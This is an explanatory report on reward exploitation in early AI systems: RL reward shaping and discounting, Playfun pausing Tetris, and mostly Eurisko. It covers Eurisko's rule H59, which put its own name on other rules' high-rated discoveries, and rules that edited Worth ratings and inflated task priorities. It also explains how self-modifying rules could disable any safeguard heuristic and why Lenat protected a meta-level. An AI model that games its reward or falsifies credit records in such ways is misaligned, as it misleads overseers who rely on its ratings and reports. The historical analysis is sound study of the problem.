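# Reward exploitation in early reinforcement learning and symbolic discovery systems

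## What a reward is and what it means to exploit one

Many programs that learn or search are guided by a score, a number that the programmer intends to be high when things go well. The program changes its behaviour, or its choice among candidates, to raise the score. This saves the programmer from specifying what to do at each moment, and it sometimes produces solutions that nobody had thought of. However, the program has no access to what the programmer wanted except through the score. Reward exploitation means raising the score in a way that does not serve its purpose.

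Three small programs have become familiar examples. Eurisko, a rule-based discovery program described by Lenat (1983) in *EURISKO*, applied a large stock of rules of thumb to find new concepts and new rules. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by entering its own name among the discoverers of valuable results. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At one stage it rode in circles. Playfun, a search program described by Murphy (2013) in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, used a recording of human play to infer a formula for what counts as winning a Nintendo game, then searched for button presses that did well by that formula. In Tetris,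 it paused the game and left it paused.

This report calls these three systems "early" because none of them uses deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that dominates the field today. The Tetris program is early in this sense even though it is from 2013.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning has the most exact vocabulary for this, and the other two programs are easiest to describe by comparison with it. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides the world into an agent, which chooses, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step the agent receives a state, which is its information about the current situation, and picks an action. The environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be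 a lookup table or a long computation, and it can be random, giving each action a probability.

One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. On a high charge it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one; on a low charge it can also return to its base and recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is one policy, and "always search" is another. Which is better depends on how many cans a search yields and how often a search on a low battery ends in a rescue.

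Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent, even when both are in the same machine. They argue that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. The agent may still know exactly how the environment computes the reward, since the boundary between them limits only what the agent controls. The theory requires this separation, but a real program has it only if someone builds it that way. Eurisko at first lacked it, because its rules had full access to the program's own code.

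### Adding the rewards up

A reinforcement learner does not aim at the next reward but at the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

An exercise in the textbook has γ = 0.5 and the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the task ends. The return at the start is

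−1 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 6) + (0.125 × 3) + (0.0625 × 2) = −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2.

Without discounting, the return would be 12. Working backward from the last reward gives the same discounted return faster, because the return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later. The return at the last step is 2. One step earlier it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and finally −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. The first step gives a reward of −1 but is still worth taking if the alternative is to do nothing and receive nothing. With γ = 0, only the −1 would count, and the learner would not take the step.

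Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. So a small reward that the learner can keep collecting may outweigh a large one that comes once. At γ = 0.99, a policy that collects 1 per step forever beats one that goes straight to a single reward of 50. This is true whether the designer meant the small reward as the goal of the task or only as a hint along the way.

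Designers can turn a task into rewards in many ways, some of which leave out something they care about. For example, a robot that has to escape a maze might receive a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. Without discounting, every run that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot has no incentive to get faster. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape fixes this.

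### Why designers add extra rewards

The natural reward for a task often comes too rarely to learn from. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of soccer, where a player gets credit or punishment only after a goal. A learner that starts by acting at random may take a very long time to reach its first goal. If earning a reward takes ten correct choices in a row, each from three possible actions, random behaviour succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts. Until the first success, every policy looks equally bad. Randløv and Alstrøm point out a further difficulty in the bicycle task, where the learner has to stay upright and get to a particular place at the same time.

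The usual remedy is shaping. The designer keeps the base reward, which defines the task, and adds a shaping reward for signs of progress, such as getting closer to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe the practice as the use of additional training rewards to guide the learner. (The word comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work, and Sutton and Barto use it for something a little different: starting with an easy reward and moving it by stages towards the real one.)

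The textbook's example of how shaping can go wrong is a chess program. The program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and each captured piece adds 0.2, with no discounting. A quick win with one capture totals 1.2, while a long loss with twelve captures totals 1.4. The loss earns more, so a learner that is good at maximizing reward will come to prefer games like it.

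Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward unchanged and put the designer's hints elsewhere, such as in the learner's initial estimates of the return expected from each state. Ng, Harada and Russell instead worked out which added rewards can never change the best policy. In practice, according to Sutton and Barto's textbook, designing a reward is often informal trial and error. If the designer dislikes what the program has learned, they adjust the reward and run the program again.

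### Credit for a result

Even when a reward does arrive, the learner has to work out how much credit to give each of the many decisions that may have contributed to it. Marvin Minsky named this the credit assignment problem in 1961.

MENACE, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in the early 1960s, used a very simple solution. It had a matchbox for each position in the game, filled with beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play as a reward, or removed some as a punishment. The scheme is crude because a good move in a lost game is punished along with the blunder that lost it, and the difference between them shows only over many games. Later methods divide the credit more finely, but they also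 infer it from the order of events.

A discovery program also has to determine which of its rules deserves credit for a valuable idea. Eurisko recorded which rules made each discovery. This is more direct than inferring credit from a sequence of moves, but it is only as reliable as the record, and Eurisko's rules could write to that record.

### Ratings and objective functions

Eurisko stored a rating, called Worth, of how valuable a concept or rule was, on a scale up to about 1000. Worth was not a reward in the textbook's sense, because a reward in that sense arrives after a step and counts towards a return. The rating stayed attached to the concept or rule, and the program used it later to decide what to run or work on. An undeserved rating therefore kept affecting those decisions until something lowered it.

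An objective function is a formula that ranks outcomes. A search program tries candidates and keeps the one whose outcome ranks highest. Playfun's objectives rank the contents of the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. The program runs a candidate sequence of button presses on a simulated console and compares the memory afterwards with the memory before. Murphy wrote a procedure that derives the objectives from a recording, on the assumption that winning always consists of some value in memory going up. The score is therefore one step further from the purpose than in the bicycle's case, where the designers chose the rewards themselves.

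This report uses "score" for all of these. In each case, the program changes what it does according to the number.

### Exploitation, malfunction and poor learning

Reward exploitation occurs when something raises the score a program uses to guide its behaviour but fails to serve the purpose of that score. The program need not intend anything or have any notion of cheating. Someone does have to know the purpose, and that knowledge lies outside the program, in the criteria the designer uses to judge its behaviour.

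Two other kinds of failure can look like exploitation from the outside. In a malfunction, the program computes a different score from the one its author intended. In poor learning, the score is correct but the program fails to raise it. Murphy's account of building Playfun includes an example of all three.

The malfunction was in how Playfun weighted the many objectives it uses at once. Each weight should reflect how far its objective rose during the recording. While writing the paper, Murphy discovered that the code also gave objectives credit for starting high, which favoured some of the worst ones. He corrected the calculation, and the quality of play improved enormously.

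An earlier failure came from poor search. The first version tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons for a single frame, a sixtieth of a second, and kept the best. At most, Mario twitched on the spot. One frame of input seldom affects progress by the next frame, so the search had almost no basis for choosing among the combinations.

Murphy encountered the exploitation while tuning a more capable version, which kept a pool of candidate plans and favoured the kinds of input that had been doing well. Sometimes "press no buttons" took over the pool until every plan consisted of waiting. Murphy attributes this to counters in memory that advance with each frame and a cursor that tracks the position in the music. These go up as time passes, so waiting usually improves some of the objectives. The program had computed the objectives correctly, but they rose without it playing the game. In response,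 he capped the weight that any one input pattern could reach and kept some of the plans completely random.

A malfunction requires a correction to the code, and poor learning requires a better learner or more computing time. More computing time does not fix exploitation and may make it worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find the loophole. The categories can overlap. Suppose a faulty sensor on the can-collecting robot registers a can whenever the arm knocks against the bin. This is a malfunction, but it also leads to exploitation if the robot learns to stand there knocking the bin.

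Strange behaviour alone is not exploitation. Murphy lists the use of bugs in the games among Playfun's more impressive feats, and when a bug carries Mario further through the level, it both raises the score and serves the purpose of advancing through the game. If the purpose were to play as the game's makers intended, using the same bug would count as exploitation.

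## How Eurisko rated and rewrote its own rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s to make discoveries in elementary mathematics. AM held each concept as a short definition in the programming language Lisp, and it created new concepts by editing old definitions. For example, it could take the definition of a set whose members are all sets, change "set" to "list" throughout, and get the definition of a list whose members are all lists. Many such edits produced something meaningful, which Lenat later called something of a fluke. Lisp suits mathematics so well that many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of code, so a small edit to one idea has a fair chance of producing another. As AM built new definitions from old ones, they grew to half a page, and the edits mostly stopped working. AM then needed new heuristics, rules of thumb for picking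 promising edits and experiments, to suit the fields it had opened up, but it could not produce good ones to add to the 243 it had.

The obvious remedy was to apply the heuristics to each other, as they had been applied to mathematics. Lenat began trying this in 1976, with terrible results. Each heuristic had an If part and a Then part. Many of these parts were more than a page of Lisp, and an arbitrary change to a page of code usually breaks it. Over the next six years, Lenat split the two parts into dozens of smaller labelled ones, each with a narrow function. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce working rules again.

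*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes Eurisko's cycle of gathering data about a concept, looking for patterns, testing hypotheses, and defining new concepts that make the best hypotheses shorter to state. AM already worked in roughly this way. For Eurisko, Lenat added two rarer steps, turning hindsight into new heuristics and changing the form in which the program stores its knowledge.

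### Rules stored as data

Everything in Eurisko is a unit, a record with named entries called slots. The unit for set union, for instance, has an IsA slot that lists the classes it belongs to and a Worth slot that contains 650. A heuristic is also a unit, with one slot for a quick test of whether the rule might apply and another for a slower, more careful test. Further slots hold the actions to take if both tests succeed, such as stating a conjecture, defining a new unit or proposing more work. Since rules and concepts have the same form, a rule that can inspect and edit concepts can also inspect and edit rules, including itself.

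Each unit also has a creator slot, which names the person who typed the unit in or the heuristic that produced it. Units that stand for something outside the program have two ratings. In the unit for a type of gun, Worth is how useful the gun is on a ship. A second slot, MyWorth, is how useful the unit has been to Eurisko, which includes factors such as whether it wasted computing time and how often edits to it led to useful results.

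### Choosing what to do next

Three nested loops run the program, and each of them selects something, works on it and then reviews what happened. The outer loop selects a topic, such as number theory or games, and stays with it for minutes or occasionally days of computing time. Each topic has an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. The middle loop takes the top task and recalculates its priority, because the reasons for doing it may have gone stale. If the task is still at the top, the inner loop collects the heuristics attached to the concept in question, or to more general concepts above it, and runs those whose tests succeed. Other things being equal, it prefers rules with a higher Worth. (The loops were units as well, so that Eurisko could improve them. According to Lenat, its attempts always ended in bugs.)

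SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, holds the log of a Eurisko run from the evening of 29 March 1981. Early in the run, Eurisko started a task to find examples of perfect squares but could not continue because it had no recorded results of squaring a number. It added a task to its agenda to obtain some, computed 200, and then returned to the first task and found perfect squares.

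### A rule applied to itself

A few tasks later in the same run, Eurisko turned to H1, a heuristic for operations that occasionally give a very good result but mostly give poor ones. Its quick test is whether the operation has any recorded applications. Its slower test is whether at least one result, but fewer than a fifth of all results, has a high Worth. If both tests pass, H1 adds a task to look for more specialized versions of the operation, since a narrower version might keep the good results and lose many of the poor ones.

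A heuristic counts as an operation, so H1 could examine its own record. It met both conditions and added a task to specialize H1, with a priority of 714. Other rules then chose which slots to alter, some at random and some for their high Worth. Eurisko made five copies of H1, each with a change in one slot:

| Copy | Slot altered | Change |
|---|---|---|
| H1-1 | Task to add | Looks for "subslots" instead of "specializations" |
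| H1-2 | Conjecture to state | Uses the Worth of H1-1 in place of H1's |
| H1-3 | Quick test | Checks "indirect applications" instead of "applications" |
| H1-4 | Message to the user | Changes a number in the print command from 13 to 5 |
| H1-5 | Slower test | Checks "indirect applications" in part of the test |

Eurisko made these shallow edits without analyzing what they would do to the rule. It replaced a term with one that it had on record as more specialized, or a number with a smaller one. H1-4, for example, differs from its parent only in how it prints a message. Eurisko relied on later experience to separate the useful copies from the rest.

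Some of that experience came in the same run. When Eurisko reached H19, a rule that deletes new units if they duplicate old ones, H1 and three of its copies fired. H1 and two of the copies requested specializations of H19. The remaining copy, H1-1, requested subslots, but the resulting tasks had nothing to change.

The log also contains enough numbers to work out how Worth set priorities. H1's code sets a new task's priority to the average of H1's Worth and the Worth of the unit the task is about. H19 had a Worth of 150, and the figures fit a Worth of 714 for H1, which gives an average of 432. H1-1's request had this priority because H1-1, a copy of H1, still used H1's Worth in the calculation. The request for specializations had a priority of 632 because three rules had made it and each additional reason added 100. But the three rules were H1 and two near-copies of it, so their agreement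 was weak evidence of the task's value. Eurisko could therefore raise a task's priority by copying the rule that proposed it.

Worth is a slot, so the rewriting rules could edit it like any other. Eurisko once chose the Worth slot of H19 at random and made a copy of the rule with a Worth of 814 instead of 150. The task of gathering data about this copy had a priority of 758, compared with 426 for the same task on a copy that had kept the old rating. The priority rose by exactly half of the 664-point increase in Worth, as the averaging implies. The new copy had done nothing to earn its rating. H19 immediately deleted the copy as a duplicate of the original, but the task remained, and Eurisko worked on it next.

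Credit worked in a similar way. Each task had a list of the rules that deserved credit for it, and each rule wrote to this list using its own code, which contained its name as text. H1-1's code still had the name H1 there, so the tasks it added gave credit to its parent. Later in the run, an edit happened to change such a name, and a copy of the heuristic H5 ended up with code that credited H5-1, another copy that Eurisko had made one task earlier. These were accidents, but they show that the credit list did not reliably record which rule had done the work. The rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries exploited a similar record.

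### How ratings and rules changed with experience

Lenat describes a case in which Eurisko learned from a bad edit. A heuristic called H12 had done well many times, so another heuristic prompted Eurisko to make it more general. Eurisko made a copy in which an AND in the quick test became an OR. The copy passed the quick test much more often than the original but passed the slower test no more often. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the If slots of a heuristic. Another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot, which is far too broad. Eurisko therefore followed each new rule only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of one of the others.

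Rules about rules could also fail in ways ordinary concepts could not. In one experiment, Eurisko created a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko rarely found good new heuristics. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. One came after Eurisko had spent a long time factorizing numbers that it could multiply quickly. It was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using the function even once. Lenat regretted that Eurisko had found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, perhaps because so many people had already searched those fields.

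### Ratings in a war game

Lenat had more success with Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. The battles involve few tactical decisions, so the outcome depends largely on fleet design. He added 146 units to Eurisko by hand to describe ships, weapons, damage and the game itself. He created the unit for the energy gun on 4 June 1981, a month before that year's tournament.

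Eurisko designed fleets and simulated battles between them, each taking 2 to 30 minutes. It then compared the winning fleet with the losing one, wrote several possible design rules that would each have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit those battles, it simulated more battles with new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design.

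The energy gun started with a Worth of 500. Dozens of simulations showed that a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to the gun, and from then on almost every ship did. Ships with energy guns kept losing, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. Its MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and had gained little from it.

Eurisko also derived a general rule from the gun's failure, that a weapon which cannot hit anything at one of the game's ranges is probably not worth buying in quantity. Energy guns cannot hit at long range, but their main problem was armour. The gun deserved its low rating, but Eurisko had attributed the failure to the wrong feature. Lenat thought the rule was a good one anyway. The simulated battles were a much more reliable guide to which fleets lost than to why they lost.

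A low Worth did not keep the gun out of the final fleet either. In the listing of the 1981 fleet that Munn, Clark and colleagues reproduce from a players' archive in *HG Starships*, all 75 ships of the main class carry some energy weapons. Two players in that discussion suspect that the weak extra weapons were meant to absorb hits. Lenat gives the same explanation for the single laser on most of his ships. Worth measured the gun's value as a weapon, but a ship could still use it to absorb hits.

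### What the fleets did

Lenat had started Eurisko off with about twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. Most other entrants brought something similar, and the game's designers had also concluded from a mathematical model that about twenty very large ships were best. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. In a typical battle, it had 81 ships against 15 after the first exchange of fire, 70 against 11 after the second, and 46 against 1 after the fourth. Most of its opponents resigned early.

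Other features depended on quirks in the rules. A small, very agile ship was almost impossible to hit. If the main fleet was losing, it could withdraw for repairs while this ship held the line, then start the battle again. Eurisko came across the trick when one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy could not destroy. In the final, Lenat explained the plan to his opponent, who surrendered without fighting. Lenat also says that a hit on the crew cuts it to the next lower power of ten, so a ship that needs 99 people and carries 101 still has enough after the first hit. The listing gives the main class a crew of 131, so his example may come from another design.

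The organizers banned repairs for 1982. Eurisko had written a general heuristic that the best choice in this game is nearly always close to, but not at, an extreme. It had derived the heuristic from designing slow, armoured ships, but the heuristic also led to a ship with practically no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the 1982 ships were fast and had no armour, and Lenat won again.

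Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game and little that would apply to real ships. He wanted to win the tournament and the loopholes helped him do that, so for him this was not reward exploitation. The organizers had a different purpose and closed the loopholes once they saw them.

### How much was Eurisko's work

Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. The program ran overnight on one or more machines, and each morning Lenat removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he understood and liked, so the ratings in this domain were partly his. He says that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, and that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own* gives the program more of the credit, saying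 that it designed the fleet on principles it had discovered itself, with "some help" from Lenat.

Players have since disputed parts of the story. Lenat wrote that the first win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. Hobby Pages' blog post *Note to Self* (2025) lists three such tournaments in 1981, with three different winners and no play-off between them, but cites no source for this. Its author still thinks Lenat's fleet would have beaten the other two winning fleets, which were conventional.

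Some players also argue that the 1981 fleet should never have qualified. The rules required a fleet to be capable of an interstellar jump of a certain length, and this one could make that jump only with drop tanks, which are extra fuel tanks that a ship discards. One contributor to *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, an online forum thread, blames incompetent refereeing. Another replies that the organizers did not ban the tanks until 1983, which fits Lenat's account of the rule changes. In *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete considers the tanks fair under the rules as written but thinks a referee should have disallowed the lifeboat trick.

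The more important dispute is whether Eurisko's heuristics mattered. According to Clark, one of the players in *HG Starships*, the game magazine that published the winning fleet did not mention a computer. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that Lenat did most of the thinking and that the program mainly played out many battles quickly. If so, anyone with a simulator and a willingness to exploit the rules might have done as well. Lenat argues against this that, with about 50 parameters per ship and 10 values for each, there are some 10⁵⁰ ways to build a single ship, far too many to try systematically or at random. But this does not rule out a simple program that keeps making small changes to its best fleet so far. Lenat also reports that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so Eurisko was not the only route to the basic idea.

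One test proposed in the thread is whether standard machine learning methods can find equally good fleets. If they can, the win is better evidence about the game than about Eurisko. None of these critics reports having played in the tournaments or seen Eurisko run, and they rely largely on Lenat's own account of how he divided the work.

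## The Eurisko rule that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made was H59, and it soon had a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited. They examined the rule, could not understand what was so good about it, and monitored it closely as it ran. Whenever a new conjecture came up with a high Worth, H59 put its own name down as one of the discoverers. (A conjecture in Eurisko is a unit that records a suspected pattern, such as one operation being a special case of another.)

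H59 exploited Eurisko's reward system by raising its own Worth without discovering anything. The rating code worked as Lenat intended, giving credit to the rules named as discoverers.

H59's rating also helped expose it, because a machine-made heuristic rated 999 was bound to attract attention. If H59 had added its name to only an occasional conjecture and its rating had settled at around 750, Lenat might have taken it for a fairly good rule and left it alone.

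### Why the false credit paid

A task's credit list often held the names of several rules. Lenat (1981) logged a run on 20 March in which H1 proposed a task and received credit for it. H3 then chose which slot to alter and added a follow-up task, whose credit list contained both H3 and H1. An extra name therefore did not look like an error, and the list did not show what each rule had contributed.

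Eurisko used these names when it judged its rules. After each task, a rule called H2 looked up the creators of any new units and picked out those whose results had never been used. If such a creator's Worth had fallen to 175 or less, H2 deleted it. Lenat does not give the formula for rewarding creators, but H59's rise implies that a rule gained Worth from having its name on a valuable conjecture. The log is consistent with this. H1's Worth was 705 at one point and 707 eight tasks later, after two tasks credited to H1 had produced new units, but the log does not include the reason for the increase.

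The last requirement was write access. Eurisko's operation for writing to a slot, PUT, could carry a note on how the new value had been obtained, for example that it was computed under a severe time limit and so was of doubtful accuracy. Lenat describes no check on which rule was writing, or on whether a rule that claimed a discovery had helped make it.

H59 also added its name only to conjectures that already had a high Worth, so it received credit for successes without being blamed for failures. A rule working as intended adds its name before the conjecture's value is known, so it receives both credit and blame.

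Lenat does not explain which edit produced the rule, but H1 already contained a test for results with a high Worth and a line that wrote a name into a credit list. Eurisko's edits sometimes changed the name in that line, and a few more edits could have combined the line with the test to produce the rule.

The false names could have done harm beyond H59's rating. Lenat recorded the creator of each unit partly so that other heuristics could look for patterns in these records, such as what a particular new heuristic tended to produce. Those patterns would have been wrong with H59's name on the best conjectures. H59's apparent successes would also have made it a candidate for generalization, like H12.

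### An invented example

The numbers and formula in this example are made up. Two rules start with a Worth of 500. The honest rule puts its name only on conjectures it has found. The self-crediting rule finds nothing but adds its name to every good conjecture. Each rule named on a good conjecture gains 50 points, and each rule named on a poor one loses 20. In half of the rounds, some third rule finds the conjecture.

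| Round | Found by | Conjecture | Honest rule | Self-crediting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | Honest rule | Good | 550 | 550 |
| 2 | Third rule | Good | 550 | 600 |
| 3 | Honest rule | Poor | 530 | 600 |
| 4 | Third rule | Good | 530 | 650 |
| 5 | Honest rule | Good | 580 | 700 |
| 6 | Third rule | Poor | 580 | 700 |

After six rounds, the honest rule has made two good discoveries in three attempts and has a Worth of 580. The self-crediting rule has made none, but its Worth is 700. If the pattern repeats, the self-crediting rule's Worth reaches 1000 in round 14, when the honest rule's is 710.

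The gap affects what the program does, because Eurisko favoured rules with a higher Worth and stopped running rules when a task's time ran out. A self-crediting rule with a high Worth would use up time that a productive rule with a lower Worth might have needed.

Splitting the 50 points equally among the rules named on a conjecture would not solve the problem. The self-crediting rule would still gain 25 points four times and end at 600, while the rule that did the work would get only 25 points for each of its own good conjectures and end at 530. The self-crediting rule would gain less from its false claims than before, but those claims would now lower the other rule's score. A better remedy would be to check each name against a record of which rules ran and what they produced, provided that no rule can alter that record.

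### Why Lenat had to protect part of the code

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added.

If Lenat had written a heuristic to remove undeserved names from lists of discoverers, this guard would have been a unit like the others. Eurisko could have edited its test so that it never applied, lowered its Worth so that it seldom ran, or deleted it. This could have happened without a rule designed to attack the guard, because Eurisko constantly changed its rules, sometimes at random. Once the guard was disabled, self-crediting rules could have gained Worth again. The rating system would also have put the guard at a disadvantage if it made no discoveries, since it would have earned no credit.

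Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. In the original design, he had seen no need to separate rules from rules about rules. The protected code gave Eurisko some of the separation between learner and reward that reinforcement learning theory assumes.

He does not say what the protected code contained or how he tested it. It would have needed to include at least the calculation that turned credit into Worth and whatever determined which rules received the credit. Even then, a rule could have gotten an undeserved rating in other ways, because the calculation depended on information that the rules supplied.

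Preventing rules from forging names would not have prevented a rule from overrating its own conjectures. In the March 1981 logs, H1 itself set the Worth of each conjecture it made about an operation. Its code averaged a measure of how close the operation's success rate was to one in ten with the mean of H1's own Worth and the operation's Worth. An extra 100 points of Worth for H1 therefore added 25 points to its conjectures, or 50 when H1 was examining itself. The formula was also stored in an ordinary slot, where Eurisko could and did edit it.

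Copies of a rule may also still have raised a task's priority by repeating the rule's request for it, as with H19. Lenat (1981) logged a more extreme case on 24 March, when Eurisko had made six copies of H1 and turned to H5, a rule that specializes units by altering randomly chosen slots. Eurisko recorded the same conjecture about H5 six times in a row, probably because H1 and its copies had all made it. The task of specializing H5 then received a priority of 1000, while a similar task with only one supporting conjecture received 709. The results did not justify this priority, since only one of the four copies of H5 that Eurisko produced had a change to the conditions under which it ran.

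### Other failures of self-modification

The other strange bug that Lenat describes alongside H59 is a machine-made rule that deleted all machine-made rules, and was itself one of the first rules deleted. He attributes this outcome to luck. If Eurisko had gone through its rules in a different order, it might have lost many useful ones first. An earlier draft in Lenat's files, *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), gives a similar example of a heuristic that destroys any unit requiring too many statistics and might eventually apply to itself.

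Eurisko also damaged its own code with changes meant to make it faster. Lisp has two common tests of equality. EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same structure, which can take longer. Two separately built lists with the same contents are EQUAL but not EQ. Eurisko had a general heuristic that if one function can often replace another and uses fewer resources, it should do so wherever possible. From this, Eurisko derived the rule that using EQ instead of EQUAL saves time, and it made this substitution in parts of its code. The changes occasionally helped, but most introduced bugs.

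A similar problem arose with NCONC, which joins two lists by altering the first one, and APPEND, which makes a copy. NCONC is faster, but other parts of a program may still need the original list. Eurisko eventually defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous, which Lenat considered a useful concept for Lisp programmers. These cases resemble reward exploitation, since the program saved time but produced incorrect results. But Lenat does not report that the substitutions raised any rule's rating, and they may have been ordinary mistakes.

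The comparison of EQ and EQUAL had a more serious consequence. Eurisko defined the set of things for which the two tests always agree, which turned out to be Lisp's atoms, the basic objects from which lists are built. It could then destroy its own environment by overwriting data attached to atoms, and Lenat found this hard to prevent. Protecting code by blocking changes to certain units would not have been enough if a rule could still damage the Lisp system underneath them.

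Some failures were easier to detect. George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves, which put the program into an infinite loop. Eurisko recorded how much time and memory each function usually needed, so it could detect when it might be in such a loop. The same records revealed machine-made rules whose supposedly quick test took longer than their more careful one, which Lenat says happened many times. These checks worked because a slow or looping rule does not falsify the records, whereas H59 changed the record that Eurisko would have used to judge it.

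### How good the evidence is

Lenat's account of H59 is one paragraph long and includes no date, code or log. The rule probably dates from after September 1980. In an e-mail of 4 September 1980, preserved in *Work for RLL stuff* (1982), Lenat told his collaborator Russ Greiner that the next step was to get Eurisko to produce some rules automatically. The journal received his paper about Eurisko in August 1982.

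Lenat says explicitly that Eurisko synthesized H59, but the label looks like that of a hand-made rule. In the March 1981 logs, Eurisko named its new rules after their parents, as in H1-4 or H5-2. Plain numbers belonged to rules present at the start of the run, and Lenat later used H61, H62 and H63 for three rules he added for the war game. He may have renamed H59, or Eurisko may have named rules differently when they were not edited copies. The label is not strong evidence against Lenat's account, but it leaves some doubt about how much he tidied the rule up before or after noticing its rating.

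Johnson's 1984 version differs in its details. In it, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their creator slots, whereas Lenat's H59 acted whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared and added itself as one of several discoverers. Johnson may have simplified the story for general readers, or Lenat may have told it differently in the interview. Either way, Lenat was the source, so the article is not independent confirmation.

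Later retellings have changed the story further. In a LessWrong wiki article by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the rule claims to have created other useful heuristics, which leads Eurisko to use it more often. Lenat does not report that Eurisko used the rule more often, though this is a reasonable inference from how the program chose rules. He also describes false credit for conjectures, not for other heuristics.

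One reason to believe the basic story is that Lenat was reporting a bug in his own program, and one that had been hard to fix. The March logs also independently show that the credit lists, the editable names and the rules for judging creators all existed, though they are much weaker evidence for the particular event. But a rule that discovers how to cheat makes a good anecdote and can make the program sound cleverer than it was.

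The reliability of Lenat's descriptions was already an issue with AM, Eurisko's predecessor. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of AM, and Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year with *Why AM and EURISKO appear to work*. According to *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, an overview of the programs, Lenat's rather informal pseudocode for AM led to misunderstandings in the criticism. That explanation is fairly kind to Lenat, since readers who cannot see a program have to rely on its author's description. The dispute was about AM and settled nothing about H59, for which Lenat did not publish even pseudocode.

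Outside assessments of Eurisko from the time are rare. One is Hayes-Roth (1983), *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project*, a three-page report from May 1983 in Stanford's library.

### The recovered program

For about forty years, nobody could check the story against the code. Lenat kept Eurisko's source code largely to himself and later said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes how it was found in November 2023, after Lenat's death. A search for the AM file names listed in Lenat's thesis led to his old directory in the SAILDART archive. The directory also contained files for Eurisko and Traveller. The archive had password-protected the files while he was alive.

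A programmer with the username seveno4 then got Eurisko running in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system it was written for. According to White_Flame, this required almost no changes. seveno4's copy of Lenat's code comes with instructions for compiling and starting the program, but neither these instructions nor White_Flame's account reports a run that produced H59.

A new run of Eurisko might not produce H59 even if Lenat's account is accurate. The program made many choices at random, and Lenat regularly removed rules and rewarded others by hand. The archived version also may not be the one in which H59 appeared, because the program changed a great deal. On 20 March 1981, it tested a concept against only thirteen original rules, H1 to H12 and HAvoid, along with copies it had made. By the time of the 1983 paper, Lenat had added rules numbered in the sixties and moved much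 of the work to a Xerox machine.

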